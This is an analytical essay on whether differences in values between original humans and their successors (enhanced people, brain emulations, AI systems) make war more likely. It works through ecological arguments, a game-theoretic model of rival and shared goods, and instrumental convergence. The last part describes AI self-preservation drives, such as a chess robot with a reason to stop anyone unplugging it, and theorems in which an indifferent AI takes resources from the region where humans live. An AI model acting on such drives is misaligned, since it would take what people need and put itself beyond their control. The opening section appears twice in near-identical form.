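# Value differences between humans and their successors, and the risk of violent conflict

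## The question, the populations and three rival answers

Humans may come to share the world with minds descended from them or built by them: people with heritable genetic enhancements, emulations of human brains that run on computers, and autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A successor population is any group of such minds that lives alongside original humans. Original humans are people without heritable enhancement, uploading or a comparable alteration. Successors might want quite different things from original humans, and writers on the long-term future have disagreed for more than two decades about whether this would make war between the two more likely.

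Ted Chu, a former chief economist at General Motors, thinks a large difference in values makes war less likely. In *How can we Prevent Transhumans’ Violent Behavior Toward Humans?* (2014), he reasons that minds with drastically different motivations do not compete, and he calls a nonviolent outcome the most likely one, though "not a certainty". The health law scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi warned in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) that a new human species would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might try to kill the newcomers first. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks differing values have little bearing on the risk of war. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that trade, contract, law and treaties keep the peace among human strangers, and that these require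 little more than that strangers be predictable and speak a language one can translate.

None of these writers measured anything. Chu argues from ecology and economic history, Annas and colleagues from the role of common humanity in human rights, and Hanson from the record of human institutions. They also picture different kinds of successors, which I suspect explains a fair amount of the disagreement.

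## The question, the populations and three rival answers

Humans may someday share the world with minds that descend from them or that they built: people with heritable genetic enhancements, emulations of human brains that run on computers, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act autonomously. A successor population is any group of such minds living alongside original humans, meaning people without heritable enhancement, uploading or a comparable alteration. Successors might want quite different things from original humans, and writers on the long-term future have disagreed for more than two decades about whether this would make war between the two more likely.

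Ted Chu, a former chief economist at General Motors, thinks that value differences between humans and their successors make war less likely. In *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, Chu (2014) reasons that minds with drastically different motivations do not compete, and he calls a nonviolent outcome the most likely one, though "not a certainty". Three scholars of health law, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), warned in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that a new human species would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might try to kill the newcomers first. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that differing values have little effect on the risk of war. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that trade, contract, law and treaties keep the peace among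 human strangers, and that these methods require strangers to be predictable and to speak a translatable language, but not to share values.

Chu argues from ecology and economic history, Annas and colleagues from the role of common humanity in human rights, and Hanson from the record of human institutions. None of them measured anything. They probably disagree partly because they picture different successors, and a claim about one group can easily be false of another. Chu's successors are remote from humans in mind and perhaps in habitat. Annas and colleagues describe the improved children of ordinary parents, born into the same society as everyone else. Hanson writes about robots and would treat them like foreigners.

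### Who the successors would be

Values can diverge by design, when someone sets them deliberately; by selection, when minds with certain wants multiply faster than others; or by drift, when each generation grows up in a different world than its parents did. All three could affect every successor population, but in very different proportions.

Genetically enhanced people would start closest to original humans. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Jon Rueda (2022) says that a species is usually identified by common ancestry, similar genomes and the capacity to interbreed. Over a very long time, heritable gene editing could make enhanced and unenhanced people so different that they could no longer have viable children together, and they would then be two species. Transhumanists, who want to improve humanity through technology, use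 "transhuman" for people who surpass present humans but remain near them, and "posthuman" for later beings who far exceed both in health, intellect and happiness. Both terms describe abilities and leave open what such beings would want.

A population can separate socially long before it separates biologically. Annas and colleagues cite the biologist Lee Silver's forecast of a split between the "GenRich" and the "naturals", caused by parents seeking a competitive advantage for their children. These parents would mostly choose talent and health, though Rueda also discusses genetic changes meant to make people more moral, which would be deliberate design of values. If the enhanced also went to their own schools and married one another, their values would drift away from those of the unenhanced. The gap in values might stay modest for generations even if the gap in ability grew large.

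Emulated minds would come from uploading, which Rueda, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as the transfer of an intellect from a biological brain to a computer. A new, accurate emulation would have the same values as the original person, but differences could grow quickly. Software is easy to copy, so if a few people allowed unlimited copying of themselves while most refused, the values of those few would soon be typical of the whole population, even if no individual mind had changed. Emulations might also run faster than brains. One that ran a hundred times faster would live through a century, with a century's worth of value drift, in a calendar year.

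AI systems have no fixed starting values. Their makers try to set their goals, so design matters more for them than for any other population. If the makers fail, the systems will not have human values by inheritance. Selection also plays a role, since firms keep and copy the systems that prove useful.

Chu does not separate robots from genetically modified humans. Zimmerman (2014), in *Book review*, describes the "Cosmic Beings" Chu hopes for as technological posthumans, free of the organic body and of the craving and aggression that come with it. So his forecast best fits successors who are least like people. It is much less clear that it covers a class of gifted children who still want houses, careers and spouses.

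### Value change between generations

Some value difference would arise even if humans never built or altered anyone. Hanson made this point in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*. In that paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of AI from human level to far beyond it, could destroy everything humans value. Hanson replied that this worry has little to do with machines.

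He starts from long-term trends. Human capacity has grown at an accelerating rate, with jumps in the rate when humans evolved from earlier primates, took up farming and industrialized. Values, as people express them in words and deeds, have also changed, and faster when capacity changed faster. Lifespans have stayed constant or lengthened, so a single life spans more change than it used to. Old people increasingly live among younger people who have more power than they do and whose commitments they dislike. The gap in values that a person lives to see is roughly the speed of value change multiplied by the length of the person's life.

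Hanson took a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon describe the danger from machines and replaced the references to machines with "descendants". The worry still applies, and he concludes that it hardly matters whether our descendants are "machines or biological meat". In a post on Overcoming Bias, he also asked whether foragers, whom he describes as egalitarian, leisurely and promiscuous, should have wanted to prevent the rise of farmers.

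This shows that zero is the wrong baseline for value change. Original humans left alone for three centuries would also produce people whose values would dismay us, so a successor population should be compared with those people rather than with people today. It does not establish how big the gap will be. When someone reposted Hanson's comment online, readers objected that human generations have differed over which god to believe in or which enemies one may kill, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and its occupants into computing hardware. One of them added that descendants have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their living ancestors. Another thought Hanson had misread the people he was criticizing, who were worried about AI loosely inspired by the brain and not about copies of actual people.

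These objections seem right about AI but much weaker for the other populations. Enhanced children would still have human parents, and an emulation would begin as a copy of a particular person. When applied to AI, Hanson's comparison depends on the disputed assumption that the new minds will fall within the range that human generations have covered.

Hanson also uses "conflict" to include nonviolent disagreement. Grandparents who deplore their grandchildren's politics are in conflict in his sense, but they rarely resort to violence over it. He can therefore hold, without contradiction, that faster change increases conflict between generations and that differing values matter little for peace.

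### Value, power and belief

A value difference is a difference in what two populations ultimately want. Suppose successors want a large forest cleared for solar panels so that more successors can exist, while original humans want the forest left standing for its own sake. Neither more information nor an exact balance of military strength would resolve this difference.

Differences in values are distinct from differences in power or belief. Two populations might want the same things, while one can build factories and weapons in a tenth of the time. They might also differ in belief, with neither side wanting a war but each thinking the other is preparing one.

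Actual arguments tend to combine these. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in the passage Hanson reworked, first raise a worry about power. They fear machines that surpass humans in manufacturing, discovery and strategy, and that humans could not negotiate with because humans would have nothing to offer. They then raise a worry about values, that such machines may incidentally destroy what humans care about unless someone has programmed them to preserve it. The pre-emptive strike that Annas and colleagues describe depends mostly on belief, since ordinary humans attack because they expect to be killed or enslaved, and they could be mistaken.

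So one can predict war with successors who have different values without predicting that the values would cause it. The test is whether the danger would fall if the successors were just as strong and just as poorly understood, but wanted what humans want. In the case of the pre-emptive strike, it is not obvious that it would.

The phrase "the same values" can also mislead, because two populations that each want the last fertile valley for their own children have similar values but incompatible aims. A population's values also include whose interests it thinks count. The posthumans whom Annas and colleagues fear might share every human taste but give no weight to the interests of ordinary humans. That would be a large value difference, though perhaps not the kind Chu has in mind when he writes of new motivations.

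### War and peaceful displacement

Violent conflict means the large-scale, organised use of force between the populations, whichever side begins it. The term covers long wars, massacres that meet no resistance, and the seizure of inhabited land by successors who bear its inhabitants no ill will. It does not cover riots and murders unless they grow into something organised.

Original humans could also lose nearly everything without any of this, through what is called peaceful displacement. Hanson gives the example of horses. When cars arrived, demand for horses' work fell, and most of them "could not afford subsistence wages". Unlike horses, humans can own property, and Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property rights could keep many human descendants alive among far richer neighbours. That depends on property rights lasting, which peace alone does not guarantee.

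Hanson was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that if a powerful AI values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run. In the passage Hanson quotes, Chalmers does not say whether they would die by force or by losing their livelihood, a distinction that matters a great deal when estimating the risk of war.

Original humans might even disappear by consent. Rueda notes that a species is extinct when its last member dies, and nobody has to kill that member. If every family chose enhancement for its children, original humans would be gone within a few generations without any violence. Rueda considers the view that humanity ought to pursue this outcome because posthuman lives would be better, and argues against it.

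Chu's optimism about violence is compatible with all of this, because someone could accept his whole case against war and still expect original humans to disappear. In an essay on the same website as Danaylov's interview *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (2014), he writes of humanity completing its "transitory role". He also imagines advanced beings explaining their world to humans, if they have kept the human species alive. He thinks this would be far less of a burden to them than a goldfish is to us. He may be right, but that would not give them a reason to do it.

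A low probability of war does not mean that a population is safe. A population that surrenders whatever its neighbours ask for will never have to fight them, and a limited war might end in a settlement that leaves both sides secure for centuries. Anyone judging a forecast therefore has to estimate the risk of war and the risk to a population's security separately, and to notice when an argument that lowers one raises the other.

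### The questions to answer, in order

No one can assess a claim that value difference raises or lowers the risk of war without knowing which successors, what sort of difference and what period it covers. The answer then depends on the following questions, which are in this order because the later ones mostly arise only if the answers to the earlier ones leave something to fight about.

1. What would the two sides contest? Land and energy are rival goods, which one side can use only by keeping the other from them. A law, or the character of a common society, is a shared good, which both sides must live with in one form. Unlike tastes might ease a quarrel over the former and make one over the latter worse.

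2. Would different goals lead to the same resources anyway? A mind that wants to prove theorems and a mind that wants to raise children may both need electricity, materials and protection from attack. If so, a difference in final wants does little to keep them out of each other's way.

3. Are those resources scarce? Chu counts on new technology, and on deserts, oceans and outer space, to give successors room of their own. How much this helps depends on how fast their demand grows and on whether they have a reason to leave.

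4. Would a bargain hold? Fighting is costly, so there is often a division that both sides would prefer to war. The harder problem is whether the side that expects to be much stronger in twenty years can give a promise today that the other has reason to believe.

5. Can law keep the peace? Hanson puts most of his weight here. So does the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would reduce the risk of their attacking humanity.

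6. What do fear and moral regard add? Annas and colleagues rest their forecast on this, and it is the exception to the ordering. Even with plentiful resources and a workable bargain on the table, people who expect to be slaughtered may strike first, and people who regard their neighbours as savages may not care that peace would be cheaper.

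## What the two sides would fight over

Chu expects peace mainly because he thinks humans and their remote successors would have little to compete for. In his view, the urge to kill serves to eliminate rivals for resources and mates in a shared space, so it has no purpose between beings who are not rivals. He supports this with Gause's law, the ecological principle that, in his version, competition is greatest between species with identical needs. He infers that transhumans "almost certainly will not covet" humans' ecological niche, just as humans no longer have to fight wild animals for food. He thinks trade and physical separation would also reduce deadly competition, but he considers the growth of new values and motivations the most fundamental protection.

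Chu admits that Homo sapiens set a bad precedent. As it spread around the world, it wiped out all its close relatives within a short period, except for great apes in jungles that humans could not reach. This fits his law, since other kinds of humans presumably wanted the same game and the same caves. Chu expects successors to differ from us more than those relatives did, because he thinks beings who copied human instincts exactly would do badly in a complex posthuman world.

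### Gause's law

Ecologists also call Gause's law the competitive exclusion principle. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". Complete competitors are two populations that live in the same territory, do not interbreed and occupy exactly the same niche, meaning they get their living in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually replace it. Hardin thought there would always be some difference in speed, since no two processes in the real world run at precisely the same rate.

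He explained the mechanism with a savings bank that has only two depositors. One earns 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million from them in proportion to what each holds. These withdrawals limit the total, much as food and shelter limit the number of animals in a habitat. The second depositor's share slowly grows until he has everything, although neither depositor does anything to the other. If they started out equal, he would need about 70,000 years to become a thousand times richer than the first.

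The principle predicts replacement, which does not require violence. Georgy Gause, the Russian biologist it is named after, kept two species of Paramecium, a single-celled organism, in the same water with a steady supply of food. One species drove the other to extinction just by eating. Ecologists call this exploitative competition, in which species use up the same resources. In interference competition, one species threatens, attacks or kills the other. *Availability of alternative prey rather than intraguild interactions determines the local abundance*, a study of two small carnivores, explains the distinction. Exploitative competition is close to what peaceful displacement would be among humans, and only interference competition resembles war.

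Chu could reply that the two often go together, as they do among carnivores. Palomares and Caro (1999), in *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, found that killing by other carnivore species accounts for up to 68 percent of known deaths in some species. According to *Predator becomes prey*, a report on martial eagles that kill lion cubs in Kenya, such killing generally occurs between species with considerable overlap in diet, and biologists often interpret it as a way of removing competitors in advance. This gives Chu some support, because it suggests that a common motive for killing is absent where needs differ.

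Successors could also have a motive to fight humans they don't compete with. Chu uses eagles and rabbits to argue that the eagle is as confined to its niche as the rabbit is, but eagles eat rabbits even though the two animals' needs hardly overlap. Gause's law describes competition rather than predation, so it gives no reason to expect safety from successors who have a use for human bodies, cities or farmland but don't want to live as humans do.

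A bigger problem is that the law is about needs, while Chu's premise is about motivations. A need is something a population must have to survive and multiply, whatever it ultimately wants. Two neighbours who worship different gods can still depend on the same well. Chu assumes that different motivations imply different needs. Whether they do depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means.

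The law would also be hard to apply in advance, even if one knew a lot about the successors. Hardin conceded that nobody can test it in isolation. If one species eliminates the other, ecologists take the law as confirmed, and if both survive, they conclude that the species must differ in some unnoticed way. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population* notes that many plankton species seem to share one niche, which makes them the standard apparent counterexample. Hardin defended the law as part of a larger system of ecological theory that one can only test as a whole. That may be enough for biology, but a forecaster needs to know beforehand whether two ways of life overlap too much. Even when they clearly do, the winner can be hard to predict. The ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade,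 and one species always eliminated the other, but the survivor was not always the same species.

Even if the ecology does apply, it is not very reassuring about the first successors. Hardin quotes Charles Darwin, who expected each new variety to "press hardest on its nearest kindred, and tend to exterminate them", and who thought that the parent species, in this case original humans, would usually die out too. Darwin's "exterminate" covers crowding out as well as killing, and one of his examples is a breed of Yorkshire cattle that farmers replaced with a better one. Still, competition would be fiercest early on, while successors resembled the people they came from, and Chu's argument would only begin to apply once they had grown very different.

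### Sea views

Hanson makes a similar point about houses in the same Overcoming Bias post that plays down the importance of values for peace. Prime property with a sea view is scarce and widely desired. If other people's descendants become much richer than yours, they may outbid yours for it. But their wealth is much less of an obstacle if they prefer a view of the mountains. Someone who worried only about richer bidders should therefore hope that other people have different values.

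Because this argument starts from what people want, it avoids Chu's leap from motivations to needs. But mountain houses and beach houses both take cement, timber and builders, so a rich population of mountain lovers would still make it more expensive to live by the sea. Hanson is also describing an auction, where the loser goes inland without violence. To apply his argument to war, one has to say when a side would rather fight than go without.

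### A model with two sandwiches and a television

In *War and Relatedness* (2013), the economists Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg model how similarity in tastes affects the risk of conflict. They wanted to explain a pattern they had found in wars between states, but the model's logic applies to any two populations. They introduce it with two people in a room that contains a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. Each sandwich is a rival good, because if one person eats it, the other can't. People with similar tastes are more likely to want the same sandwich, and perhaps to fight over it. Now suppose the room contains a television that both people must watch. The choice of programme is a shared good, because one person's viewing takes nothing from the other's. In this case, people with similar tastes are less likely to fight over the remote control, because they are more likely to agree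 on what to watch.

The first part of the model describes where tastes come from. Every population has a taste of type A or type B. A new population inherits its parent's type with probability μ, between one half and one, and otherwise has the opposite type. An ancestral population splits in two, and each half later splits again. Two populations with the same parent are siblings, and two that share only a grandparent are cousins.

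Siblings have the same type if both inherited their parent's type or both departed from it, which happens with probability

μ² + (1 − μ)².

The path between two cousins contains four acts of inheritance, two on each side, and the cousins match if the number of departures is zero, two or four. The probability of that is

μ⁴ + 6μ²(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)⁴.

If μ is 0.8, siblings have the same type with probability 0.68, cousins with probability 0.565, and unrelated populations with probability 0.5. Closer relatives are more alike on average, although any particular pair may differ.

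The second part is a game between two states. One state holds a prize, such as a port or an oilfield, which is also of type A or type B with equal probability. The prize is worth more to a state whose taste it matches, but every state wants it. The other state can leave the holder alone or challenge it. A challenged holder can surrender the prize or fight. If it fights, the war harms both sides and the winner takes the prize.

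Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 to a state that likes that type of prize and 40 to a state that does not. Each side loses 25 by fighting, whoever wins, and the two are equally strong, so each wins half the time. On average, war leaves a state that likes the prize 25 better off than walking away (half of 100, minus 25) and a state that does not 5 worse off (half of 40, minus 25). Since a war takes two willing sides, it breaks out only when both states like the prize.

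The probability of war is therefore half the probability that the two populations share a taste, because a prize suits a shared taste half of the time. At μ = 0.8, it is 0.34 for siblings, 0.282 for cousins and 0.25 for unrelated populations. More closely related populations are thus more likely to fight, as Chu concluded, and this argument doesn't depend on ecology.

War is avoided in two ways. A holder that does not like its prize surrenders it when challenged, and the payoffs imply that this happens half of the time, however closely the populations are related. In the remaining peaceful cases, the challenger has no interest in fighting for the prize and leaves the holder in possession, with a probability of 0.16 for siblings and 0.25 for unrelated populations. So as the populations grow more different, undisturbed possession, rather than surrender, replaces some of the wars, which is about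 the best result Chu could ask for.

It assumes that populations hold things at random, but people mostly live in places that suit them. If the holder always likes what it holds, each probability of war doubles, to 0.68, 0.565 and 0.5. Differences in values still reduce the risk, but from a much higher starting level.

### The television

In an appendix, Spolaore and Wacziarg replace the prize with a shared good. Both sides benefit from it no matter who is in control, but the side in control chooses its type. Two populations with the same taste have nothing to fight about, since either would choose the type the other wants. If their tastes differ, the side without control gets a type worth 40 to it instead of one worth 100. An even chance of gaining that 60 is worth 30, which is more than the 25 it would give up by fighting. The side in control has just as much to lose, so it fights back.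 War now breaks out whenever tastes differ, which at μ = 0.8 has a probability of 0.32 for siblings, 0.435 for cousins and 0.5 for unrelated populations.

Spolaore and Wacziarg compare populations of the same generation, whereas successors would live alongside the population they came from. Under the same inheritance rule, a parent population and its direct offspring share a taste with probability 0.8. They are therefore more likely than sibling populations to go to war over rival goods, and less likely to go to war over shared goods.

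| Relation between the two populations | Probability of a shared taste | Probability of war over a rival good | Probability of war over the form of a shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and offspring | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Siblings | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Cousins | 0.565 | 0.282 | 0.435 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the values of original humans also kept changing, as Hanson expects, the two populations would soon be more like siblings or cousins than like parent and offspring. μ could also differ from 0.8 for populations whose makers choose their values. Careful designers might bring it close to 1. If the makers of an AI system lost all control of its goals, the "unrelated" row might fit better.

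Most goods fall between a sandwich and a television. Spolaore and Wacziarg handle these cases with two more quantities: the share of a good's benefits that reaches the side without control, and the probability that the side in control can change the good's type. Populations with the same tastes fight when the share is small, which with the numbers above means less than half. Populations with different tastes fight when both sides receive some of the benefits and the side in control can easily change the type. An example is the forest that successors would clear for solar panels. Humans can benefit from the forest without owning it, but its owner could clear it in a season.

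### How the cost of war decides between the three answers

So far, war has always reduced a state's payoff by 25. If the reduction were more than 50, no state would fight over the prize, because even a state that liked it could expect to gain no more than 50 from fighting. If it were less than 20, every state would fight, since an even chance of a prize worth only 40 is worth 20. For rival goods, the populations' tastes therefore affect the risk of war only when the reduction is between 20 and 50.

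Spolaore and Wacziarg state this condition in general terms. Let R be the value of a prize of the preferred type, let d be the fraction of that value a side loses if the prize is of the other type (0.6 in the example), and let c be the cost of war to each side. If the two sides are equally strong, tastes affect the risk of war over rival goods only when

R(1 − d)/2 < c < R/2.

For shared goods, two populations with different tastes fight when

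c < dR/2,

which in the example means a cost below 30.

One model therefore produces all three competing answers. Value difference lowers the risk of conflict over rival goods when the losses from war would be in the middle range, as Chu expects. It raises the risk of conflict over the form of shared goods when the losses would be small enough to make those goods worth fighting for, as Annas and colleagues fear, though for different reasons. It makes no difference, as Hanson holds, when the losses would be so large that nobody fights over anything. One could see his trade, contracts, law and treaties as ways to keep the losses that large. When the losses would be very small, value difference also has no effect on conflict over rival goods, because everyone fights.

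A larger difference in tastes makes peace more likely over rival goods such as land, but less likely over shared goods such as law. Chu writes of drastically different motivations, which corresponds to a large d. If d rose from 0.6 to 0.9, tastes would affect the risk of war over rival goods at any cost between 5 and 50, so unlike populations would leave each other alone in many more situations. But populations that disagreed about a shared good would now fight over it at any cost below 45.

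Whether value difference raises or lowers the overall risk of war depends on what the two populations mostly quarrel about. Suppose that all their disputes have equal stakes, and that the losses from war are small enough for them to fight over both sorts of good but large enough for tastes to matter. Combining the two sets of probabilities then shows that value difference lowers the risk if fewer than a third of the disputes concern shared goods, and raises it if more do. The threshold is this low because people who disagree about a shared good always have something to fight about, while people with the same taste fight over a rival good only when it is one they like. If populations always like what they hold, the threshold is one half. Nobody knows what the proportion would be for humans and successors, but Chu could be wrong even if most disputes concerned rival goods.

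How much the two sides would fight over rival goods, and how much over shared ones, probably depends on whether they live in the same society. Spolaore and Wacziarg think that states mostly fight over rival goods such as territory, and that quarrels over shared goods arise mainly between groups under one government, which must have a single capital and a policy on the language used in schools. Their 2017 paper, *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict*, applies the same reasoning to cultural differences between groups in general. Enhanced people would begin life as citizens of the same countries as everyone else, and emulations might well do so too. Their countries would need one rule on whether a person who makes a thousand copies of himself gets a thousand votes, and different tastes would not reduce conflict over that rule.

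Conquest creates shared goods where there were none before. The published version of *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016) adds that rulers have more reason to conquer populations similar to their own, because conquerors have to govern the people they acquire and would prefer them to want the same kind of government. By that reasoning, successors with very different values would find original humans unattractive to rule. This makes conquest less likely only if the successors would have to keep the inhabitants along with the land.

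What the two sides fight over may also depend on their size. *Groups in Conflict* (Mayoral and Ray 2016) argues that the groups in a conflict tend to be small when the prize is private, like oil, and large when it is public, like political power. A natural explanation is that a large group has to divide the oil among many members but loses nothing by sharing power. If the same holds for successors, a few thousand early emulations would be more likely to fight over a power station, and a few billion later ones over the constitution. If emulations are easy to copy, their number could grow from thousands to billions fairly quickly.

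### Why a much weaker side yields

The analysis so far assumes that the two sides are equally strong, which would be unlikely for humans and their successors. In the model, each side's probability of winning is its share of the two sides' combined military strength. A population with a tenth of that strength would therefore win 10 on average by fighting for a prize worth 100, but it would still lose 25 in the fighting. So it gives up a prize it holds as soon as the stronger side asks, and never challenges the stronger side for a prize that side holds.

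Both sides therefore need a reasonable chance of winning before there is a war. With these numbers, each side needs at least a 25 percent chance before it will fight over a rival good, so there is no war once one side is more than three times as strong as the other. For the shared good, where only 60 is at stake, the limit is about 1.4 times as strong. A successor population that went from weak to dominant would be most likely to fight while the two sides were close in strength. After that, the model predicts peace, with original humans giving up whatever the successors demanded.

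This holds only if the side that yields can live without the prize. In the model, a side that yields gets none of the prize but is otherwise unharmed. If the prize is a population's only farmland, or the power supply that keeps a city of emulations running, yielding may mean death, so even a 10 percent chance of victory is worth taking. Very weak populations may therefore fight for what they need to live, even when they will probably lose, and give up everything else without resistance.

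To avoid violence, the stronger side must also be content with taking the prize, and some animals kill their competitors as well. According to *Dietary partitioning of Australia's two marsupial hypercarnivores*, carnivores that eat similar prey are especially likely to attack and kill each other when one is two to five times bigger than the other. Presumably the larger animal can then kill a competitor at little risk to itself. The study's direct evidence that Tasmanian devils kill the smaller spotted-tailed quoll is thin. It reports only four cases of significant amounts of quoll fur in devil droppings, and the fur might have come from scavenging. The possibility still matters for successors, because a large gap in power makes a two-sided war unlikely but does not by itself prevent the stronger side from massacring the weaker, which would be violent conflict even if the victims could not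 resist.

The basic game also doesn't let the two sides divide the prize. Spolaore and Wacziarg add that option in another appendix. When both sides like the prize, an even split is worth 50 to each and war is worth 25, so both would prefer to split it. But one side might attack while the other is still negotiating. In the example, the split is stable as long as a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 percent to no more than 75 percent. Even then, war is possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. So the 0.34 figure for siblings is the risk if bargaining always fails, and the true risk could be far lower.

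### Wanting things for oneself and wanting the world to be a certain way

Whether something is a rival good or a shared good depends partly on the thing itself. A sandwich feeds one person, and a country has one constitution. It also depends on what the two sides care about, which affects how widely Chu's argument applies.

Responding to Hanson, Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, agrees that shared values matter little if sharing a value means that each person wants the same thing for himself. In her example, two people each want the same pleasure, and neither would mind if the other preferred croquet. But people who want AI systems to share human values usually mean that the AI should want humans to have what humans value. Grace thinks this would in principle be far better than trading with a being whose values differ, since you would gain more from a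 world economy devoted to pleasing you than from one that merely did business with you.

A value can concern the life of the person who holds it, or how things go in the world, whoever's life is affected. Suppose successors want no animal to suffer anywhere, and original humans want to keep farming livestock. The two sides do not compete for meat, because the humans want it only for themselves and the successors want none. In Hanson's terms, one side likes the sea and the other likes the mountains. Yet the successors would object to every livestock farm on Earth, including those on land they would never visit.

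This suggests that values of the second kind turn the whole world into a shared good, though neither Grace nor Spolaore and Wacziarg draw that inference. Both sides live in the same world, so someone who wants it free of suffering livestock is in the position of the viewer who has to watch whatever programme the other person picks. In the model, a difference in values of this kind makes war more likely, and the sandwich argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. Only one side needs to hold such values for a dispute to arise. Humans might be happy to let successors live as they please, but the successors would still want the farms closed.

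Shared values can lead to conflict or cooperation, depending on the kind of value. Two populations that each want the last fertile valley for their own children are set against each other, but if both want the valley to become a nature reserve, they have a reason to cooperate. So a claim that successors with human values would be safer, or more dangerous, is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of value they would share.

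But many wants about the world are easy to reconcile. If successors want a great library somewhere and humans want a rainforest somewhere, one planet has room for both. It is harder to reconcile wants about what happens everywhere, such as a ban on some practice, and wants with no upper limit, such as a wish for as many minds as possible, which would eventually require the rainforest's land too. People also often care only weakly about distant events. Many people today deplore what goes on in other countries but would never support a war to stop it. In the model, weak concern means that little is at stake, so the prospect of even modest losses from war is enough to keep the peace.

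Humans have both kinds of value, so enhanced people and emulations would start out with both. The makers of AI systems could in principle choose which kinds to give them. A system that wanted only a secure supply of electricity for itself would at least demand only rival goods.

The successors Chu hopes for do not seem that modest. He expects them to outgrow much of what humans mean by love, freedom, happiness, justice and faith, and he presents this as a reason for peace. But freedom and justice are largely about how a society should treat its members, and humans would find it hard to agree on common laws with a population that had a very different idea of justice. Chu also thinks that a transcendent part of these values will probably survive because it can further cosmic evolution. Successors who cared about the course of cosmic evolution would want something not just for themselves but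 for the whole universe, including the part where humans live.

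## Whether different goals still need the same resources

Chu's argument from Gause's law works only if minds with different motivations also have different needs. The main objection is that energy, matter, computing power and safety help with almost anything a mind could want. Two populations might then compete for all four even if they share no final goal. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which writers on AI developed to predict the behaviour of minds whose final goals nobody knows.

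### From a chess robot to a general thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He thought that any sufficiently advanced system would have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid murder or bank robbery in doing these things.

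The same reasoning applies to resources that belong to someone else. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get them. The argument alone gives no reason to prefer any of these, because a chess robot would buy its electricity if that were more efficient than stealing it. The argument therefore directly supports a forecast of competition, but it supports a forecast of violence only where violence is the most efficient method.

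In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The first thesis is close to Chu's premise that successors could have motivations quite unlike ours, but the second is a reason to reject what Chu infers from that premise.

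Bostrom thinks that with mature technology an agent could turn matter and energy into nearly anything it wanted. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that plan the planet's future, and defences to protect it. But his claim is strongest for an agent with no significant rivals. An agent that competes with others of similar power may lose more than it gains by expanding, and he says strategic considerations complicate its reasons for expanding in ways that nobody fully understands. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, two populations are most likely to fight while they are close in strength, which is the case where Bostrom's claim is weakest.

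### An agent that does not care about humans

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the argument mathematically to test the reply that a powerful AI system with no interest in humans would ignore them.

In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region. It also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its score is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

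U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Let humans live in region h. The agent is indifferent to h if Uₕ is the same whatever state h ends up in.

The theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action in a region that produces some new resource and uses up none permanently. Their example is building solar panels, which generate enough energy to replace what went into making them. The first theorem states that if a region h contains a cheap lunch that requires only resources an optimal plan leaves unused, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from h. The agent loses nothing by doing this, but it may not gain anything.

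The second theorem adds the assumption that the agent can gain by taking resources from h. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without those resources. If the resources would let it score more than u there, then every optimal plan takes resources from h. This is because a plan that leaves h alone scores at most u elsewhere, and the agent loses nothing by taking resources from h, since it values every state of h equally.

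An agent that cares somewhat about h may do the same. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of h can make to the agent's score. By the third theorem, every optimal plan takes resources from h if they would let the agent score more than u + Δ elsewhere. If the agent could score 100 elsewhere without h's resources and 130 with them, every optimal plan would still take them when Δ is 20. When Δ is 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the outcome depends on what the agent wants h to be like.

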